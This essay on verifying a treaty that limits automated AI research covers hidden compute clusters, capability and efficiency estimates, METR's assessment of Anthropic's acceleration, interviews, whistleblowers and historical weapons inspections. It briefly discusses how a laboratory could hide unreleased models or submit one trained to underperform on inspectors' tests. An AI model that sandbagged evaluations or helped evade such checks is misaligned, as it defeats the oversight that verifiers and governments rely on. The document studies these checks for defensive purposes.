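A fixed stock of hidden chips would also become more useful over time. If the agent work a chip can do keeps growing 1.8-fold a year, as Epoch AI's estimates for the past year imply, the same chips will support more than five times as many agents after three years. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader raised a more extreme case, in which researchers learn to build superintelligence with very little compute. Both governments could then run it in secret, and neither could check that the other was not doing so.

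### How far a covert project would get

The main reply is that a covert project would be slow. OpenAI alone was using about 850,000 H100-equivalents for research and development at the end of 2025, nearly thirty times the 30,000 in the example. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project calculates that a project using the missing 1.5% would take more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion and a decisive strategic advantage. That result depends on how much a shortage of compute slows research, which is disputed. The AI Futures Project team also thinks covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal began after AI had taken over most research.

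Small experiments can also be misleading. Scher notes that many ideas that work at small scale fail in larger models, and that the value of several of the most important innovations depends on scale. To confirm its discoveries at larger scale, a covert project would need more chips, which would make it easier to find.

A secret project would also struggle to recruit. Scher guesses that if governments made frontier AI research a crime, the effort devoted to it would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls this figure speculative. A state running its own secret programme could promise its staff protection, though colleagues abroad might notice when well-known researchers stopped publishing. Automation makes recruitment less of an obstacle, because copies of a capable model don't need recruiting and a project with fewer people has fewer who might reveal it.

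Finally, the project would have to stay hidden for as long as it ran. Suppose the chance of discovery is 3% a month, a figure invented for illustration. The verifier would have a 97% chance of finding the project within ten years, but only a 17% chance within six months. The risk of exposure is a good safeguard against covert research that takes a decade, but not if agents can achieve something important in half a year.

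Agents on the hidden cluster could run thousands of small experiments and pass the best ideas, as a few pages of text, to a declared laboratory with plenty of chips for testing them at scale. The cluster wouldn't have to build a powerful model itself, so the time needed to build a superintelligence on hidden chips alone is a poor guide to the risk of this kind of cheating. Inspectors at the declared laboratory might notice important changes that they couldn't trace in the logs, or models that improved faster than the recorded research could explain.

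## Inferring automation from the pace of a rival's progress

A government that knows roughly how many chips a rival has, how many researchers it employs and what data it buys can look for signs of automated research from abroad. If the rival's models improve faster than those inputs normally allow, something else is speeding up the work, and automated research is one possible explanation. Economists reason the same way when they subtract the contributions of labour and capital from the growth of output and call the remainder productivity. Both methods have the same weakness, because the remainder includes everything that nobody measured.

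### Measuring compute efficiency

Compute efficiency describes how little computation a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If last year's model took 10²⁵ operations to reach a certain test score and this year's takes a quarter of that, efficiency has risen fourfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains how researchers combine efficiency with the size of a training run:

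effective compute = compute efficiency × training compute.

A laboratory can raise its effective compute tenfold with ten times the chips or with methods and data that are ten times as good. A verifier looking for automated research wants to isolate the improvement in methods and data.

To do that, it needs each model's training compute, release date and capability. Capability is awkward to track because models soon answer nearly every question on any single test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale with the equation

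score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and a sets how steeply scores rise. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. If a is 3, a model half a unit better scores 82% and one half a unit worse scores 18%. A computer finds the values that best fit all 1,324 known scores. Because many models took overlapping sets of tests, two models that never took the same one can still be compared. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

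Researchers then estimate efficiency in one of two ways. They can pick a narrow band of capability and see how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls, or they can fit a statistical model that links compute, capability and time. Little data is available for either method. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. An estimate based on that pair alone would have efficiency growing fivefold a month, or 244 million-fold a year.

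The more sober estimates that Epoch AI collected range from threefold to twentyfold a year, with very wide margins of error. The best-known threefold estimate has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64, and Scher's guess of twentyfold has an 80% interval of 2 to 200. Ho and colleagues' main method gives sixfold. Epoch AI's post gives a guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) notes that existing estimates still differ by an order of magnitude.

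Some of the measured gains may not come from new research. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. A rival that used existing methods in larger training runs could therefore appear to have discovered better ones.

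### How late the signal arrives

Suppose efficiency normally triples each year, and automation doubles the pace, so that efficiency triples every six months. After t years, normal research would have raised efficiency by a factor of 3ᵗ and automated research by 9ᵗ. The ratio between them is 3ᵗ, or about 1.7 after six months and 3 after a year.

A verifier that can measure efficiency only to within a factor of E can't be confident that the gap is real until the gap exceeds E. The gap takes 12 × ln E / ln 3 months to grow that large. If the rival releases each model six months after finishing it, the verifier has to wait another six months.

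| Measurement error | Months until the gap exceeds it | With models released six months late |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 8 | 14 |
| Factor of 3 | 12 | 18 |
| Factor of 5 | 18 | 24 |
| Factor of 10 | 25 | 31 |

If a rival publishes no training details, the verifier's estimate of its efficiency could plausibly be off by a factor of three, because any error about training compute causes a proportional error in this estimate. If the rival also releases its models late, the verifier would get its first clear signal after 18 months, by which time the rival would have made three years of progress at the normal rate.

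The table assumes that the verifier knows the normal rate of progress. If that rate could be anywhere between twofold and fiftyfold a year, a rival whose efficiency grew ninefold a year might be automating its research or might just be typical, and waiting longer would not show which.

The best remedy is to compare the rival with its own past, using the same tests and the same way of estimating compute, so that constant errors cancel out. Some evidence suggests this works for time horizons, another measure of capability. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10%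 in every version of the analysis.

A verifier could also skip the compute estimate and watch only the capability index. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained about 14 points a year on the index since late 2024. The index would respond less to automation, however, because adding chips also raises it. If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. If efficiency progress doubled in speed, efficiency would grow ninefold a year and effective compute 36-fold. Because the index rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, it would rise only 1.44 times as fast as before, or about 20 points a year.

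The 95% or 90% intervals that Epoch AI gives for individual models are several points wide. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro an interval from about 2.4 points below its score to 4.4 points above it. A rival gaining six extra points a year would need five to nine months to get that far ahead of its old trend. Even then, one high score might mean only that the rival had built one unusually good model.

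### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to measure a laboratory's pace relied on the laboratory's help. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small METR team, equivalent to two or three full-time staff, spent 11 weeks ending in late October 2026 interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and examining test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during the period and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

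METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the capability index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explainer, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. To look for acceleration, an analyst fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divides the second slope by the first. METR compared the period since October 2025 with the 19 months before it. It dated models by when most Anthropic employees could use them, so it could include models the company never released.

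Scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggested that this figure might be lower because the combined data revealed that Anthropic's earlier models were better than its own index indicated, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

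Most of the METR team concluded from all its evidence that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. They also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

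Readers can't check that guess, because much of the evidence for it was in the redacted material described earlier. METR says that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to combine it. According to Bot Mutiny, it included estimates of algorithmic progress, the quantity a verifier would most want. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety research.

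Doubling the overall pace of progress requires a great deal of automation. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, compute efficiency has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Researchers also need compute for experiments, so if labour and experimental compute matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up in efficiency. Cotra rounds the result to between four and nine times. The figure might now be nearer ten, because the easiest improvements get used up faster. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast, on average. In Anthropic's March survey of 130 research staff, the median answer was about four times as much output.

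A modest change in pace could therefore reflect a lot of automation. Under Cotra's assumptions and the growth rates used above, an overall speed-up of only 1.3 times would mean that research labour had grown almost threefold. An outsider might easily dismiss such a small change as noise.

Even people with access to the same data can disagree about whether a laboratory has crossed a threshold. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but said they might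 already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If a treaty set its limit at twice the earlier pace, governments would have the same disagreement with far less shared data.

### What an outsider could have seen

An analyst without inside access would have noticed that something had changed, but would have struggled to say what. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the public models alone were consistent with a less worrying explanation, in which Anthropic made one big jump with Mythos and then returned to its old pace. The scores of unreleased models ruled out that explanation. Mowshowitz adds that recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published with an earlier model.

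METR published its assessment 13 months after the date at which it split the data. The table gives a similar figure, 12 months, for an error of a factor of three, although METR only began work in August. A rival government would have had no interviews, no internal scores and no company publishing its own estimate of the acceleration.

Time horizons are easier for an outsider to measure, because anyone with access to a model can test it. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities AI research depends on were growing quickly but becoming harder to measure. Tadepalli reports that the time horizons of the best models have doubled every four to seven months, or grown roughly threefold to eightfold a year.

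The trend is less informative about judgement, which automated research also needs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A verifier relying only on the time-horizon trend might therefore overestimate how much research a rival could automate. Horizons also measure only what a model can do, and a laboratory with a very capable model might still use people to choose and run its experiments.

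### Other reasons for fast progress

Before accusing a rival of automating its research, a verifier would have to rule out more ordinary explanations.

The simplest is that the rival has more chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that Anthropic and OpenAI have been able to expand their compute faster than the world as a whole, so national totals are a poor guide to any one laboratory. Even a correct figure for training compute would leave out experiments. In Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the speed of software progress is proportional to

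labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If a laboratory quadrupled its research compute and changed nothing else, this formula implies that it would progress 1.87 times as fast, with no help from AI. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers speed up has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Allowing for this, he estimates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, whereas METR estimates 80%. A declaration that listed compute for experiments separately would help settle such disputes.

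Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can also produce a sudden gain. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities using about 3% of the training compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs severalfold across a broad range of tests. In the worked example, a threefold reduction would look the same as a year of doubled progress.

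Copied models tend to be uneven, which a verifier can test for. The smallest copy of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, scored 84% on a set of maths problems, against 97% for the original. On a set of difficult science questions it scored 34%, against 72%. Copying is also much better for catching up than for taking the lead, so it would not easily explain a rival that moved ahead of everyone else. The company that owns the stronger model may also have evidence of copying. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens, far more than the 4 billion or so that can be enough to distil R1.

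Better data could explain a large part of the progress in efficiency, and laboratories spend billions of dollars on it. Surge AI, which supplies training data, has had more than $1 billion in revenue. These purchases leave contracts and payment records that a verifier could ask to see. But if the laboratory's own agents write the training data or build the practice tasks for reinforcement learning, better data would itself be a product of automated research, and the verifier could not treat it as a separate explanation for the progress.

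A single human discovery is harder to rule out as the cause of a speedup. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. AI agents could do very little research then, so an inspector who treated a sustained near-doubling in pace as proof of automation would have raised a false alarm.

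Large-scale reinforcement learning might also explain Anthropic's acceleration. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that the 2024 acceleration was almost entirely OpenAI's. The public index shows no such break for Anthropic's models until late 2025, when their pace roughly doubled too. On this view, Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) also attributes some of the recent speed-up to progress getting easier, and gives reinforcement learning as an example. METR's evidence led it to favour AI assistance as the main current cause, but outsiders can't weigh that evidence against the simpler explanation.

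Time may help to separate the two. Discoveries spread quickly. For example, several laboratories released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. If a rival kept a faster pace long after its competitors had adopted the same methods, a single discovery would be a less convincing explanation. Automation might also keep raising the pace as each model helped build the next, whereas nostalgebraist describes a straight line on either side of one break. A verifier needs several more models to tell a curve from a straight line, which adds months to the delays in the table.

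Finally, the rival may have trained its models to do well on the tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the acceleration in measures that focus on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Ho and colleagues' equation can reveal this kind of specialisation. Claude models did better than it predicted on a coding test, and several did worse than predicted on a test involving images.

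A verifier could write its own tests, keep them secret and include tasks that need judgement. If the rival's models improved only on well-known benchmarks, targeted training would be the likely reason. But acceleration from automation could also show up first in programming and mathematics, because research agents also do best where they can check their work. A narrow improvement would therefore make automation less likely but would not rule it out.

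### Unreleased models and open weights

All of this depends on having the rival's models to test. A laboratory can use a model for months before releasing it, and may never release its best one. A government that wanted to hide automated research could have its laboratories release only older models, and the index would then show a slowdown. It could also have them stop releasing models, which other states might find suspicious but couldn't use to measure the rival's progress.

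A treaty could reduce this problem by requiring laboratories to declare each model when employees start using it, the point METR used for its dates, and to submit it to agreed tests. The tests could run in the sealed evaluation environment that Cankaya proposed for re-running workloads, so the model would not have to leave the building. The verifier would supply secret questions and receive only the scores. It would still need the attestation and log checks described earlier to make sure that the laboratory had submitted its best model and had not trained it to underperform.

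Chinese developers currently expose much more than American ones do, because many of them publish their models' parameters. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, test it as often as they like and count its parameters. A common rule of thumb then gives the training compute:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × training tokens.

DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek says it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI's estimate for R1 is 4 × 10²⁴, which is higher because R1 needed further training. For OpenAI's o1, a closed model of the same period, Epoch AI has only a speculative figure of 4 × 10²⁵. The United States can therefore track the compute efficiency of Chinese laboratories far more closely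 than China can track that of American ones.

This evidence has gaps as well. The developer reports the number of training tokens, which can't be worked out from the parameters. Understating it would make the developer look more efficient than it was, and overstating it could hide an acceleration. The formula also leaves out failed runs and experiments. And if a developer has distilled an American model, its apparent efficiency partly reflects American research.

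China's laboratories could also stop publishing their models. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that Alibaba had shown signs of moving towards closed releases. Developers close their models mainly for commercial reasons, but a treaty could give them another reason if foreign inspectors used open models as evidence of violations. A laboratory that was violating the treaty would then be the first to close its models. Negotiators could avoid creating that incentive by requiring the same test access to every leading model, published or not.

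## Interviews, whistleblowers and societal verification

The people who build a state's best models know how quickly those models are improving and whether people or AI do the work, even if the state stops releasing them. Baker and colleagues count interviews, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence among six ways to verify an AI agreement. These three need little new technology, so states could start using them sooner than trusted chips or network taps. But Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

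Staff can tell inspectors things that logs don't record. In the invented example of the learning-rate schedule, a researcher approved 310 changed lines after four minutes. An inspector would still want to know whether the researcher felt free to refuse the change, and whether a manager had told the team to accept whatever the agents proposed. Colleagues may know. They may also know about unwritten orders, such as an instruction to put people's names on agents' ideas, or about a team that moved to another building and stopped discussing its work.

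### How an interview programme would work

The verifier first needs a complete list of staff, because a laboratory could leave out the people who know most. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the list with published papers and social media, and checking that each person has the knowledge their role requires. A laboratory could send impostors, but each one would know about the deception and could report it. The list should also include maintenance workers, buyers, accountants and lawyers, who may know about an undeclared data centre even if they have never seen the code that runs there.

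The verifier then picks names at random, so that the laboratory can't choose its most reliable staff. Suppose 30 of the 800 researchers in the sample declaration know about an undeclared project. With 75 interviews, the verifier has a 95% chance of interviewing at least one of them. But most will probably keep quiet. If each has a 10% chance of revealing something when interviewed, 75 interviews have only about a 25% chance of exposing the project, while interviewing all 800 would have a 96% chance. Five interviewers could see everyone in 20 working days if each interview took an hour. The 25% and 96% figures are correct only if the 30 people decide independently, which they won't if someone has briefed them together.

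Interviewers would see people one at a time, preferably on the same day, and ask several members of a team about the same piece of work. They might ask who suggested a new schedule, what the team had tried before, and who could have stopped a large test. They would then compare the answers with one another and with the log. If three people remember a planning meeting but the log shows an agent proposing the idea two days earlier, they are either lying or misremembering, and the interviewers can ask for the meeting's calendar entry.

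Watching people's faces for signs of lying would not help much. In a 2006 review, Bond and DePaulo found that people correctly distinguished lies from truth about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Unexpected questions work better. In a 2009 experiment, Vrij and colleagues interviewed pairs of people who had eaten lunch together and pairs who had only rehearsed a story about doing so. Questions that the liars had expected revealed little, but with unexpected requests, such as drawing the restaurant's layout, the researchers could classify up to 80% of pairs correctly. Those liars were volunteers with a few minutes to prepare, whereas a government could rehearse its researchers for weeks. Baker and colleagues think more reliable lie-detection technology would strengthen interviews, but they don't recommend developing it because governments could abuse it.

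They also describe a way for employees to check a declaration without telling the verifier any secrets. The laboratory loads its declaration onto a computer, and an employee reads the parts that concern their own work. Representatives of both sides stay in the room but can't see the screen. The verifier takes only a hash of the files, to confirm that the laboratory has shown its employees the same declaration it made elsewhere. The employee then says whether the parts they read are accurate. For example, if the declaration says that people designed every experiment last quarter, a researcher would know whether that was true of their own team.

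Interviewees still need protection after the interview. If all interviews last equally long, the laboratory can't identify informants by the length of theirs. The verifier could also check on interviewees at intervals and require an explanation if any are dismissed or disappear. The inspected party has a legitimate reason to question its staff afterwards, to find out whether the verifier pressed them for trade secrets, but it could also use that conversation to intimidate them. Baker and colleagues would let the two sides agree in advance on what the verifier may ask, which would at least make improper questions easier to recognise.

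### Interviews with Iraqi scientists

United Nations inspectors relied heavily on interviews in Iraq, with mixed results. For four years after the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq denied ever having had an offensive biological weapons programme. The inspectors found records showing that in 1988 it had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria. Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. The officials the inspectors questioned could not plausibly explain the difference, and on July 1, 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk. It still denied having put them into weapons.

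Five weeks later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq assumed that he would talk, so it admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and led inspectors to a farm where it said Kamel had hidden more than half a million pages of documents. Kamel told the inspectors that he had ordered the weapons destroyed, but officials who later cited his defection as grounds for war rarely mentioned this. In February 1996 he returned to Iraq on a promise of pardon, and members of his clan killed him within days.

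In November 2002 the Security Council gave a new inspection team the right to interview anyone in private, at a place of its choosing, and to take people and their families out of Iraq. The first scientists the team approached insisted on having an Iraqi official present. On March 7, 2003 the chief inspector, Hans Blix, reported that the team had asked 38 people for private interviews and 10 had accepted its terms, seven of them in the previous week. He warned that it was hard to rule out undue influence inside Iraq. The inspectors left 11 days later without having interviewed anyone abroad.

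American investigators found no stockpiles in Iraq after the invasion, so the scientists who had denied having weapons were largely telling the truth. Their denials had persuaded few people, because frightened scientists would have said the same thing if the weapons existed. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 50% chance of a violation, and that anyone who knew about one would deny it 95% of the time under threat. Ten independent denials from people who would know would lower the estimate only to 37%. If private interviews and real protection reduced the 95% to 60%, ten denials would lower the estimate to less than 1%. A government that complies with the treaty therefore has a good reason to let its staff speak freely, because their denials won't clear it otherwise.

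The same war also showed the harm a false report can do. An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball told German intelligence that he had worked on mobile biological weapons laboratories. The American secretary of state used the story in his February 2003 speech to the Security Council, although the CIA had not been able to question the engineer. In 2011 the engineer admitted he had made it up. Someone seeking asylum or a reward has a motive to invent violations. Baker and colleagues would therefore reward whistleblowers only when other evidence confirms their claims. For automated research, that evidence could be a log entry, a job number or a rack power reading from the time the informant gives.

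### Testing whether staff understand the research

Bodkin and colleagues designed comprehension audits to keep people in control of AI research, but a verifier could adapt the method to test whether people did the work that a laboratory credits to them. A team that designed an experiment should be able to say what it tried first and why it changed course. If the team only approved an agent's work, its answers may be vague.

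Auditors choose a piece of work and read its design documents, code and results without telling the researchers which piece they chose. They then call a meeting at short notice so that the researchers have no time to study. The organisation proposes who will attend, but the auditors check the names against the history of the work and can summon others. The meeting might last up to 90 minutes. Researchers may use AI to find a file but not to answer a question, and they must say when an answer rests on something they learned after finishing the work. No one has to know everything, as long as someone can explain each important part. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, work that depends on the research stops until it does.

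Some evidence suggests that many teams would find this difficult. Bodkin and colleagues examined public AI code from 224 organisations. A typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. Over the same period, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate for changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Comments are only a rough measure of attention, and open-source projects differ from private laboratories. But Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

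One audit wouldn't prove whether a person or an agent led the research. Staff could fail an audit of research that people led, because people forget their own work and experts leave. A careful researcher could also pass by learning to explain an agent's design well, which would be a success under the original proposal. Many audits together would be more informative. If a laboratory declared that people led 90% of its research but its staff couldn't explain a quarter of the sampled projects, the verifier would have good reason to trace those projects through the logs.

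The method would also lose one of its main safeguards if it were used in treaty inspections. Bodkin and colleagues want the meetings to be free of blame, with no effect on anyone's career, so that researchers have little reason to cheat. Between rival states, a poor answer could become evidence against the researcher's own government. The auditors would also need months of access to a laboratory's code and plans, so it would be more realistic for domestic auditors to run the meetings while foreign inspectors choose some of the projects and see the grades. The United States may soon have such auditors, since Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

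### The Soviet biological weapons programme

A verifier can interview and audit only the people and projects it knows about. If a state has hidden a programme completely, the verifier may have to wait for an insider to come forward, which can take a long time, as it did with the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that secretly developed weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth, but satellite pictures of laboratories and fermenters could not confirm it, because vaccine factories have them too.

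In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Leningrad institute in the Soviet biological weapons network Biopreparat, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris. He described the network and its work on plague, which gave Britain and the United States specific places to ask about. Soviet leaders kept denying the programme but let a British and American team visit four sites in January 1991. The hosts evaded questions, but at one site a junior employee mentioned work with smallpox, which senior staff then denied. Ken Alibek, the deputy head of Biopreparat, helped mislead the visitors. He moved to the United States in 1992 and described the programme in far more detail than Pasechnik had. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme that year.

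Alibek put Biopreparat's workforce at more than 30,000, yet about 15 years passed before a senior insider, Pasechnik, told the West about it. Many employees had heard only a cover story, and the state controlled their travel, post and telephones. Pasechnik could talk because he had permission to go abroad. If a treaty had given every researcher a safe and regular opportunity to speak, the West might have found out before that trip.

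### Channels that a state cannot block

A government can block whistleblowers' messages as well as punish whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues point out that encrypted messaging offers little protection to someone whose computer the state has compromised or whose desk it films. They propose that the inspected party regularly send relevant employees to a building near the laboratory, secured by the verifier. All of these employees would go, whether or not they had anything to report, so a visit would not identify anyone as a whistleblower. The largest suppliers, such as TSMC, have too many employees for this and would send only those most likely to know about a violation.

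The two sides would agree that a visitor may describe a violation and suggest where to look, but may not hand over copies of models, data or code. The inspected state would still worry that regular private meetings with its best researchers would give its rival an ideal chance to recruit spies. Staff from a neutral country could run the building, but both governments would have to trust them.

Rewards might persuade more people to come forward. The SEC, the American financial regulator, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties their information helps secure, and awarded about $600 million in 2023. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three people shared $83 million after exposing Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money. An AI treaty would probably produce no fines to share, so its members would have to set up a fund for rewards. Baker and colleagues also suggest asylum,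 which someone who has accused their own government may value more than money.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), goes further, because it would ban some kinds of AI research outright. Article IX of the draft treaty, as published on the website If Anyone Builds It, covers how the ban would be verified. Each state would create an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, penalise violations and run a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries. An international body could interview people who had done the restricted research or now worked close to it, monitor their jobs and whereabouts, and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

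Monitoring where researchers work might reveal a secret project early if several specialists left their jobs within a month and none had a known new employer. But it would permanently monitor people who have done nothing wrong and produce a list of each country's most valuable scientists. Between 2010 and 2020, assassins killed at least five scientists linked to Iran's nuclear programme, so governments would have reason to fear how a rival might use such a list. Under a treaty that only capped or delayed automated research, random interviews would be easier to justify.

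### Legal protection in December 2026

American law only partly protects AI whistleblowers. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that no single federal law covers all whistleblowers, and that private employees are mostly protected only when they report specific kinds of wrongdoing. Automating AI research is legal, so an employee who warned about it might have no protection. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

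The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. People who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, according to *S. 1792*, a page on the bill tracker LegisLetter, which recorded no progress on the bill between its introduction in May 2025 and June 2026. Senators have since proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. AIWI (2026), which supports AI whistleblowers, wants the bill to also protect people who go public after official channels fail. Congress does not appear to have passed any of these protections by early December.

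California's SB 53 already protects some employees, but only when they report a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also covers only staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traces such limits to late amendments. An engineer who noticed that agents had taken over a training team would probably meet neither condition.

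Retaliation is hard to prove even under good laws. In October 2026, three employees whom OpenAI had dismissed said the company had punished them for speaking out about safety, while OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Twenty House Democrats then asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). A foreign inspector who learned that an interviewee had lost their job would face similar conflicting accounts and have less access to the evidence.

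The European Union gives whistleblowers broader protection. Its whistleblower directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2, 2026, and protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees. If someone suffers harm after making a report, the employer has to prove that the report was not the reason. The Commission's AI Office runs an encrypted reporting channel. But the AI Act does not limit how much research AI may do, so a report that AI agents had taken over a laboratory's research would not necessarily describe a breach.

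China has no general whistleblower law, only scattered rules. Its criminal procedure law requires the authorities to protect people who report crimes, and market regulators can pay up to 1 million yuan for reports of serious violations. These rules cover reports to Chinese authorities, but an employee who gave a foreign inspector details of a laboratory's work could be prosecuted under the counter-espionage law, which since 2023 has covered documents and data related to national security. Supplying state secrets to foreigners can be punished with life imprisonment.

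In the United States, passing trade secrets to a foreign government can also bring up to 15 years in prison, and the law's exception for whistleblowers covers only confidential reports to American officials or a lawyer. A treaty would therefore have to require each state to change its law so that agreed kinds of reports to the verifier were no longer crimes. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the wartime atomic bomb project, proposed a similar change for nuclear disarmament in the 1990s. He wanted every country to make it both a right and a duty of its citizens to report violations to an international body.

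### What citizens and scientists might notice

Rotblat called this societal verification. It includes reports from anyone outside official inspection who notices something wrong, such as neighbours, suppliers, journalists and researchers at other companies. In 2002, for example, an Iranian opposition group publicly revealed the secret enrichment plant at Natanz. Much of the evidence about automated research is already public because researchers talk about their work. Selsam's remark, for instance, revealed something about review at OpenAI that satellites could not have detected.

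The United States and China are the two most likely parties to a treaty, and China would learn more about American laboratories from societal verification than the United States would learn about Chinese ones. American researchers change companies, post online and speak to reporters, while China can censor the press and punish people who talk. American negotiators would therefore have a strong reason to insist on regular private visits, which depend less on a free press.

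Public discussion also produces rumours, and researchers may exaggerate how much their agents do, either to impress investors or raise an alarm. A claim is more useful if several people who don't know one another make it, or if it includes a detail that inspectors can check.

### Fewer people to ask

All these methods depend on people who know what is happening, and automation leaves fewer of them. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors listed by OpenAI for GPT-4, 529 by Meta for Llama 3 and 1,254 by Google DeepMind for the first Gemini. In a 2025 interview cited in the notes to MIRI's draft treaty, David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge amount of compute to develop a frontier model.

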